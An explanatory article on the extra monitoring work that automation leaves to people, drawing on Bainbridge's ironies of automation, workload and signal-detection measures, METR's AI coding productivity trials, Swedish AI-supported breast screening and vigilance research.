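# The burden of supervising automated systems: added monitoring work and fragmented workflows

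## From doing the work to supervising it

Automation means that a machine or program does a task, or part of one, that a person did or could do. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, defines it a little more narrowly, covering only functions that people formerly carried out. Automation often gives its buyers what they want. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, give the example of cargo ships and oil tankers, which can sail with as few as 8 to 12 people, compared with 30 to 40 four decades earlier. The people who stay aboard also have new work, which is to watch equipment that navigates and steers and to step in when it fails. A person in that position is a supervisor, meaning someone who watches an automated system, checks what it does and can intervene, rather than someone who manages staff.

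Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A helmsman who turns the wheel whenever the ship drifts off course is controlling it directly. He sees the error, corrects it and looks again. If he enters a heading into an autopilot instead, a computer does the measuring and correcting, and he supervises the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, used the term for people setting the starting conditions for such a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Monitoring, which means watching a system or its output for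 errors that call for action, is the one function that continues when nothing is wrong.

### Four functions a machine can take over

How the person's job changes depends on which part of the task the machine takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

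Suppose a driver crossing a busy city has a phone that only gathers information, by collecting traffic speeds and showing them on a map. The driver still has to read the map, judge which route is quickest, choose one and drive, with the small added task of noticing when the map is out of date. If the phone also analyses the information and forecasts an arrival time for each of three routes, the driver no longer has to estimate the times, but may need to check whether the forecasts allow for a street market that blocks one route on Fridays. If the phone also decides, it picks the route and announces the turns. The driver steers and can overrule it, but this takes some independent idea of the alternatives, which a driver who has stopped looking at the map may not have. If the car also acts, by steering and braking for itself, the driver's remaining job is to watch the road and the car and to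 take the wheel in time when needed.

At every stage, the driver does less of the original task but must check more of what the machine does, with less first-hand information to check it against.

### Workload and situation awareness

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task demands. It differs from how busy the person looks or how well the task goes. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes workload as the burden on the operator of meeting the mission's requirements, and notes that someone can perform well while the burden is unacceptably high.

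The usual way to measure that cost is to ask. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, the de facto method for finding out how hard a task was. Its origins lie in a programme that Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, described in 1988, in which people rated ten possible components of workload across 16 experiments. The finished questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure (which it calls temporal demand), effort, frustration, and the person's own view of how well the task went. NASA's manual sets out the scoring. The person rates each scale from 0 to 100, then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the overall score is

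workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15.

Suppose someone watches a quiet control panel for an hour, then rates mental demand at 60, physical demand at 5, time pressure at 20, effort at 65, frustration at 80 and performance at 40. (The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number is bad.) With weights of 4, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 3, in the same order, the overall score is about 60, while the plain average of the six ratings is 45. Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions, with conflicting results about which was more sensitive.

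A score of 60 has no fixed meaning. Hart reviewed 550 studies that had used or discussed the questionnaire and thought the field was still far from establishing a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. People rate a task partly by comparison with what they have just done, so the scores are best for comparing conditions within one experiment. Hart also noted that undemanding monitoring tasks can score very high. Only about 3% of the studies involved visual or auditory monitoring, compared with 14% for flying and 9% for driving, so the most widely used workload measure had been used relatively little on the work that automation tends to leave to people.

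Situation awareness, which is distinct from effort, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Lee and Seppelt describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost it after the satellite positioning signal dropped out and the navigation system switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on its intended course while it drifted miles away. Nearby boats, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water did not alert them before the ship ran aground. Lee and Seppelt give no indication that the crew were overworked. Hart found that studies correlating situation awareness with workload had produced positive, negative and zero relationships, and considered both concepts ill-defined. Making supervision less tiring may therefore leave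 the supervisor no better informed.

### Scoring a monitor

To judge how well someone monitors, researchers need to count more than the errors the person catches. In signal detection theory, every judgement has one of four outcomes. Suppose a program fills in 1,000 invoices, 50 of them wrongly, and a clerk checks them all. Flagging a faulty invoice is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound invoice is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The table gives invented results for the same clerk on three days.

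| Day | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 | 2.1 |
| Reluctant to flag | 25 | 25 | 16 | 934 | 2.1 |
| Tired | 25 | 25 | 95 | 855 | 1.3 |

The clerk catches only half the faults on both of the worse days, but for different reasons. Sensitivity is the ability to tell faulty invoices from sound ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the clerk wants before flagging one. On the reluctant day the clerk's sensitivity is unchanged but the criterion is higher, so hits and false alarms both fall. On the tired day hits fall while false alarms stay the same, because the clerk finds it harder to tell the two kinds of invoice apart. Sensitivity is usually measured as d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard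 deviations. On the alert day, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1.

The remedy depends on this distinction. Rest might restore a tired clerk's sensitivity, but a clerk who is reluctant to flag items might need only a different instruction about which ones to flag.

A strict criterion is not necessarily a fault, either. A clerk who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes down should flag an invoice when its appearance is sufficiently more likely for a faulty invoice than for a sound one. In theory the threshold for "sufficiently" is

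(number of sound invoices ÷ number of faulty ones) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

With 950 sound invoices and 50 faulty ones, the first ratio is 19. If the program improves until only 5 in 1,000 are faulty, the ratio rises to 199. A sensible clerk who knows about the improvement will want evidence about ten times stronger before flagging an invoice, and will miss a larger share of the remaining faults. This adjustment could explain some of what looks like carelessness in people who supervise reliable machines.

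### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known argument that automation can make the human part of a system harder is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries, in which operators run continuous or batch processes from a control room, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The paper came at a receptive time. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, recalls that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators to eliminate human error.

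Bainbridge argues that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to replace them with automation. But designers also make errors, and those errors stay in the system. More important for operators, designers never manage to automate everything. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job or thought to support. The psychologist Paul Fitts had proposed a more deliberate division of work in 1951, which was to compare what people and machines each do better and allocate functions accordingly (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024, *The ironies of ‘human factors’*). Bainbridge thought this was insufficient too, because it ignores how people and machines work together and what keeps people skilled and motivated.

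The operator is left with two tasks, monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it (or calling someone more experienced who can).

Bainbridge wrote that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm for basic monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator has to know how the process should behave. In a batch process, where the right temperature or pressure changes from minute to minute, that takes special training or displays.

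A company installs an automatic system because the system does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, more quickly and by more exact criteria, no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is hard to see what the operator should judge them by. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Designers could make the computer use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, but that may mean giving up some of the efficiency they wanted.

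To take over, the operator needs practised skill in controlling the process, working knowledge of how it behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its present state. Bainbridge argued that monitoring maintains none of these adequately. Skills fade without use, and seldom-used knowledge is hard to retrieve. Building a picture of the current state takes time. Operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no such period. The takeover is also likely to come when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator should be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

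In Bainbridge's view, automation therefore gives the operator a task that only someone already in control of the process could do. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Which steps rested on evidence

In 1983, some steps of the argument rested on experiments, others on experience of the industry, and several on logic alone. The differences in support are easy to miss because the argument is so tidy.

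The claim about limited attention had the strongest evidence, from laboratory experiments that Norman Mackworth reported in 1950, but applying it to control rooms was still an inference. The claim about manual skill had only partial support. Bainbridge cited several studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Those studies compared different groups of people and did not test whether skilled operators came to perform like beginners after years of monitoring. Bainbridge said only that a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Bainbridge also reported no test of how much an operator's mental picture of the process suffers when a machine has been in control. Some relevant evidence comes from an experiment, cited by Strauch, in which Wickens and Kessel found that people detected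 system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring automation.

Bainbridge's evidence on how supervisory work affects operators was an anecdote and a correlation. At one automated plant, the night operators switched to manual control whenever no manager was there. A preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues linked processes that were easy to control and gave coherent information with less stress, lower workload and better health, but it could not show which caused which.

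The claims about leftover tasks, checking a superior machine and the need for training rest on reasoning. The claim about checking is the most open to challenge, because it holds only where a person must repeat the machine's work to check it, which is often unnecessary. A completed sudoku, for example, is much faster to check than to solve. A person may also have evidence that the machine lacks, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did when the water changed colour, and can then catch an error even if the machine usually navigates better. Bainbridge's conclusion is strongest for decisions that are fast, have many inputs and leave no result that a person can inspect separately.

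Bainbridge's paper cited mixed evidence on whether supervision adds work overall. In a study that A. R. Ephrath described in a 1980 talk, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. But Ephrath and Laurence Young reported in 1981 that although people did better by hand when managing a single control loop, they did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge took this to suggest that such help is best used when workload is high.

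## When supervision saves time and when it costs time

When a machine takes over a task, someone has to check its work, and that person saves time only if checking is quicker than doing the task. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) compares decades of research on automation with early studies of AI systems that write text and code. It describes how equipment for detecting nearby aircraft shifted pilots' workload to supervision without reducing it. Pilots reported spending more time dealing with the equipment and trying to understand it, when they would otherwise have concentrated on flying.

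### The break-even condition

Suppose an office worker answers customers' letters and could have a program draft each reply. Writing a reply by hand takes m minutes. With the program, the worker spends s minutes giving instructions and c minutes checking the draft. A share e of the drafts need correction, and each correction takes k minutes. On average, the program saves time if

s + c + e·k < m.

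Suppose a worker takes 10 minutes to write a reply by hand. With a program that drafts replies, the worker spends 1 minute requesting each draft and 4 minutes checking it, and one draft in five needs a correction that takes 12 minutes. The average is 1 + 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.4 minutes per reply, which saves about a quarter of the worker's time. If the replies are more complicated, so that checking takes 6 minutes and 30% of drafts need correction, the average rises to 1 + 6 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6 minutes. The worker would then be faster without the program, even though it gets 70% of the drafts right.

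The worker has to instruct the program and check its work on every letter, including those it answers perfectly. In the easier case, halving the error rate would save 1.2 minutes per letter, while halving the checking time would save 2. Even if the program never made a mistake, each letter would still take 5 minutes of the worker's time as long as the worker kept checking.

Correcting a draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch because the worker has to find out what is wrong and follow unfamiliar reasoning before repairing it, and may discover only halfway through that the draft is beyond repair. Someone who could recognise a bad draft immediately would throw it away and spend the usual 10 minutes writing a new one. That would bring the average in the harder case down to exactly 10 minutes, so the program would neither save nor waste time.

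The condition leaves out time spent learning to use the program, waiting for it, and getting back into a task after an interruption. It also counts all minutes equally, although a minute of checking and a minute of writing may not be equally tiring.

### Errors that the check misses

So far the worker has caught every error. Suppose instead that the check catches only a share h of the faulty drafts, and that each one that slips through eventually costs L minutes of apologies and rework. The average cost of a letter becomes

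s + c + h·e·k + (1 − h)·e·L.

Suppose that each missed error in the easier letters adds two hours of work. If the worker catches 90% of the faulty drafts, the average total time is 9.6 minutes per letter, still slightly less than writing by hand. At 80%, the average rises to 11.7 minutes, and using the system no longer saves time. Yet the worker's time at the desk falls slightly, from 7.2 to 6.9 minutes, because the worker makes fewer corrections. A manager who measured only desk time would conclude that things had improved.

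A fair comparison also has to count the mistakes people make when writing by hand. If 2% of handwritten replies contained errors that also took two hours each to resolve, writing by hand would take an average of 12.4 minutes per letter. The program would then be worth using even with the less careful checker.

The same reasoning gives the point at which checking stops being worthwhile. Compared with sending every draft unread, a check pays for itself if

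c < h·e·(L − k).

If one draft in five is faulty and checking catches 90% of the faulty ones, a check saves about 19 minutes per draft on average, well over the 4 minutes it takes. If the program improves until only one draft in a hundred is faulty, the average saving drops to about 1 minute, and the same check takes more time than it saves. Checking a very reliable machine is worthwhile only if the check is quick or a missed error would have serious consequences.

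### Doing the task and checking the machine

The condition cannot hold if people still do the whole task themselves, as the operators in Ephrath's 1980 study apparently did. They spent m plus the time it took to check the computer, which is more than m however accurate the computer is. Bainbridge reports the study in one sentence, without figures, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens or how much it matters.

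Having both a person and an automated aid make the same decision can still make sense when the aim is accuracy, since two independent judgements may catch more errors than one. But when the aim is to save labour, people have to stop doing some of what they did before, and they then depend on the aid being right.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a reliable and an unreliable aid with experienced air traffic controllers. The aid helped the controllers detect conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The controllers worked in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed arrangement that would give pilots more freedom to choose their heading, altitude and speed, and the main responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Metzger and Parasuraman note that organisations often introduce automation to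 relieve operators at the busiest times, and they wanted to know whether it would do so here.

In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

The first result is a benefit, and it counts against any claim that supervising a machine must be harder than doing the work. The second shows the risk of relying on the machine. If controllers had searched for every conflict as thoroughly as they did without the aid, its mistakes should have made little difference to what they found, but the aid would probably have given them little relief. The finding about imperfect automation concerns one conflict in a simulator, so it is weak evidence of how many conflicts controllers would miss in ordinary work, or how reliable an aid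 would have to be to make up for those misses.

### Experienced programmers with early-2025 AI tools

Programming suits the break-even calculation because a programmer can either ask an AI tool for a piece of code or write it by hand. Simkute and colleagues describe an early comparison in which programmers who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers who used traditional autocomplete. The Copilot users who did finish were no faster. The researchers who ran the comparison thought that judging whether the generated code was correct had become a bottleneck and often led people into unsuccessful debugging.

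*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

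Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours on average, and developers could use AI for 136 of them but not for the other 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the researchers fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip, AI could not appear to raise productivity by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

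Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

Since nobody had to use the AI, developers who could tell when it was slowing them down should have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as one of five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. The other four fit the terms of the break-even condition:

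- The developers knew their projects very well, so working by hand was quick. They were slowed down more on kinds of task they had done before. On unfamiliar ground AI could help a great deal, and one developer who was new to a programming technique estimated that it had saved three hours.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers said that AI did worse in them. It sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code, which then took time to find and undo.
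- The tools were not very reliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and starting again by hand.
- Much of what the developers knew about their projects was not written down anywhere. The AI did not know, for instance, that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

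Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, but checking does not explain the whole slowdown. On 44 tasks with usable screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, review and cleanup would account for about 11 of the 19 extra minutes. The AI should also have saved some time on writing code, so other activities must have added more than the remaining 8 minutes. Developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for output. They also spent time writing prompts, and they sat idle somewhat more. Some checking may have been counted as testing and debugging, which the researchers tracked separately. They warned that their evidence on any single cause was only suggestive.

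Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have been willing to work more slowly in exchange. The trial measured completion time, so it cannot show whether their work became more or less tiring.

### Newer AI tools

The slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025 and developers who were unusually hard to help. Becker and colleagues said that more reliable AI could reverse it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. By then many developers were using AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction.

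| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect, but there is good reason to think the estimates are too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment was therefore missing the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem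 worse.

Agents made it harder to measure how long tasks took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and then found it difficult to say how much time the original task had taken. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but they regard their data as very weak evidence of how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers could partly predict which tasks AI would speed up, even though the original group had badly misjudged its average effect.

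Developers' estimates of the benefit are far larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of increased value of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured. The balance has probably moved in favour of AI since the first trial, but neither the experiment nor the survey gives a reliable figure for the time saved.

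The time a programmer saves can also become work for a colleague. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that slower code review limited the gains from AI agents in a sample of 718 firms.

### Why checking was cheap in Swedish breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can reduce work while people still supervise it comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. This takes a lot of labour, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

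*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which an AI risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The score ran from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists first read the image without these marks and then switched them on. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

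*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups of nearly equal size.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cases discussed at a consensus meeting | 2,023 | 1,958 |

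Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone might refer more cases to consensus meetings, where two radiologists look again at difficult images, but the proportion of cases referred hardly changed.

Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, so Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the comparison group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In terms of the break-even condition, the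 trial found no sign that saving labour led to more missed errors.

Several features of the procedure kept supervision from taking much time. The AI scored the images automatically, so radiologists did not have to instruct it. They also had little extra checking to do, because one of them was going to read each image anyway. The AI removed the second reading for more than nine examinations in ten. Its output was a number and a few marks on an image the radiologist was already looking at, whereas the developers in METR's study had to work through unfamiliar code line by line.

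The AI's mistakes were also easy to deal with. A radiologist could dismiss a false mark without repairing anything. The AI placed about 1% of examinations in its most suspicious group, and radiologists called back only 39% of those women for further tests. If the AI gave a low score to an image that showed a cancer, one radiologist could still find it.

The trial does not show exactly how much of the saving was due to the AI, because it had no group with one reader and no AI. A clinic could cut its readings by nearly half by dropping the second reader, although an earlier meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite suggests that it would then find 0.44 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. The AI let the clinic make most of that cut without an apparent loss of accuracy.

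The researchers also did not measure time. Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, and at that rate the 48,444 readings saved in the full trial come to about 970 hours. The saving would be smaller if AI made each reading slower, but it would disappear only if the average reading took about 79% longer, which seems unlikely. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a separate study in which radiologists took 149 seconds per case with AI and 146 without, and does not count the difference as an increase.

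The results come from one Swedish reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI. Still, other programmes have reported savings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports a 33.5% reduction in radiologists' workload in Denmark's national programme.

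Some of the remaining readings find very few cancers. Among the first 80,000 women in the Swedish trial, radiologists found only six cancers in the 30,464 examinations that the AI had scored from 1 to 7. That is about one for every 5,000 readings, or 100 hours of work at 50 readings an hour. For scores of 8 and 9, they found one for every 212 readings, or about 4 hours of work. Whether the low-risk readings are worthwhile depends on how much a screening programme values finding one more cancer. Lång and colleagues favour leaving the final decision to a radiologist, partly because the legal position of an AI that reads alone is uncertain. The radiologist must then stay alert while reading thousands of images that almost never show cancer.

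## Why attention fails during long monitoring

People who watch for rare events tend to catch fewer of them over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It matters for automation because people who supervise machines that seldom fail spend long stretches watching when nothing happens. After about 75 years of experiments, psychologists agree that the decline occurs in laboratories, but they still disagree about its cause and how far it carries over to ordinary work.

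### Mackworth's clock test

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred moves, it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip.

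Mackworth had some people watch for one hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detection dropped sharply after the first half-hour and stayed low, but a break restored it completely. He also gave two groups a second thing to attend to during a two-hour watch. One group had to wait for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but detection improved sharply when a call after an hour encouraged them to try harder. The other group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, when they knew to expect more signals. This had no effect on their detection.

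The telephone result suggests that the watchers could still see a skip when something roused them, but knowing in advance that the next few minutes would be important was not enough to rouse them.

### Fifty minutes as a factory inspector

Mackworth measured what people missed. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) also asked people how the monitoring had felt. They had 64 students at the University of Cincinnati play quality inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Each student sat alone in a soundproof booth, without a watch or phone, and knew only that the session would last no more than 90 minutes.

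Each student watched a screen that showed 1,000 pictures of parts, 20 a minute, each for a fifth of a second. Each picture showed a large green dot with a smaller dot on either side. Both small dots were 1 cm from the large one, except in the 50 faulty parts, where one of them was 1.5 cm away.

Robertson and colleagues believed that repetitive monitoring leads to "mindlessness", in which people go through the motions and stop trying to pay attention. In 1997 they introduced a reversed monitoring task to make people respond mechanically. In a later experiment, half the students did the standard task, pressing a key when they saw a faulty part, and the other half did the reversed one, pressing it for every good part and holding back for the faulty ones. If Robertson and colleagues were right, students should have found the reversed task less demanding and less stressful than the standard one.

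Detection fell over the 50 minutes in both groups. The groups performed almost equally in the first ten minutes, but by the end the standard group was catching fewer faults than the reversed group. This seems inconsistent with the idea that the reversed version causes more mindlessness. However, the reversed group raised more false alarms (15.8% compared with 3.0%). Grier and colleagues suggest that people who must be ready to hold back a key press sometimes have trouble starting one.

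At the end, half of each group filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The average scores for the two versions were nearly identical and near the upper end of the scale, far above those of other students who had sorted playing cards by suit. The remaining inspectors filled in a stress questionnaire and reported more worry and distress, and less engagement with the task, than the card sorters did. They also reported more intrusive thoughts about their performance than before the session.

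The comparison with card sorting is limited because the sorters worked for only 4 minutes. Sorting cards for 50 minutes might have received a high score too. The decline in detection was statistically clear but not large. Time on watch explained about 10% of the variation in detection in the standard version and 1% in the reversed one.

Other studies also suggest that monitoring is hard work, although researchers had traditionally seen it as tedious but undemanding. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed workload ratings, brain measurements and studies of stress. They found that workload in monitoring tasks is high, and that both workload and distress rise as the task gets harder. All three had worked on Grier's experiment, so their review is not an independent check on it. But it suggests that an employer who automates a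 job and leaves someone to watch the machine should not assume that the person is resting.

### What makes the decline larger or smaller

One influence on attention is the event rate, the number of things the watcher has to look at per minute, whether or not they are signals. Another is how much the task relies on memory. Noticing that one of two lines on a screen is longer than the other is easier than noticing that both are slightly longer than usual, because the second judgement requires the watcher to remember the usual length.

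The effects of memory demands and a fast pace can combine. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, describes experiments that Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979. Listeners had to detect either a tone hidden in a burst of noise or a tone slightly louder than a standard tone they had to remember. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Listeners caught fewer signals over time in all four conditions, but their ability to tell signals from other sounds declined only when they had to rely on memory and the sounds came quickly.

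People are more likely to miss a rare signal than a common one, even when the two look the same. In a 1969 experiment, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, people reported more of them correctly but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a difference, not better at seeing it.

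People's expectations about how often signals will occur may also explain part of the decline over time. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, noted that experimenters usually gave people a short practice in which signals were far more frequent than in the real session. People therefore start out expecting too many signals and gradually learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation. At first people report more signals than occur, and over the session their reports fall towards the true number. A supervisor who trains on a simulator full of faults and then moves to a machine that hardly ever fails may well go through the same adjustment.

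It is not entirely clear how the faintness of signals affects the decline in attention during long monitoring. People miss faint signals more often, but they do so from the first minute. Klein and Feltmate report that Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a decline over time in both easy and difficult versions of a task in which a clock hand briefly paused.

How long a signal lasts may matter more. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that there was no decline for signals that persisted. A supervisor whose mind has wandered can still notice a warning lamp that stays lit, but will miss a skipped step on a clock. Reliable warnings that a signal is about to come also remove the decline, because people no longer have to attend closely all the time. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) gives the example of a simulated air traffic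 display on which people watched for planes on a collision course.

### Seeing less, or reporting less

A watcher who catches fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them (lower sensitivity) or may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). The watcher may also have lapses, looking away or thinking about something else and taking in nothing. The table shows how the three differ.

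| What has changed | Hits | False alarms | Very obvious signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity | Fall | Stay the same or rise | Still caught |
| Stricter criterion | Fall | Fall | Still caught |
| More lapses | Fall | Fall | Sometimes missed |

Researchers have argued since 1963 over whether long monitoring lowers sensitivity or makes the criterion stricter. That year, two teams applied signal detection theory to the problem. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and her colleague found lower sensitivity. For a time the evidence favoured a stricter criterion. But in 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions, and found that sensitivity had fallen in the great majority of them. The average effect size was 0.71, which researchers usually call medium to large.

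That result may be partly a measurement artifact. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that most monitoring tasks produce too few false alarms to separate sensitivity from the criterion. Suppose an inspector sees 10 faulty parts and 190 sound ones in each ten-minute period, as Grier's students did. The inspector catches nine faulty parts in the first period and seven in the last, with no false alarms in either. If the inspector has only become more reluctant to report faults, false alarms should also have become less likely, but a count of zero cannot fall. The formula for d′ is undefined at a false-alarm rate of zero, so researchers often substitute half a false alarm. The calculated d′ then drops from about 4.1 to 3.3, which looks like a loss of sensitivity even if only the inspector's willingness to report faults has changed.

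Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to report any word that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. A second group also saw occasional names of creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for signals and led to more false alarms. By comparing responses to these decoys with responses to the real signals, the researchers found that people had become stricter over time about what they reported, but their sensitivity had not fallen.

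Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, objected to the theory and methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the older research, and they think it is wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task. But they accept that too few false alarms can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not.

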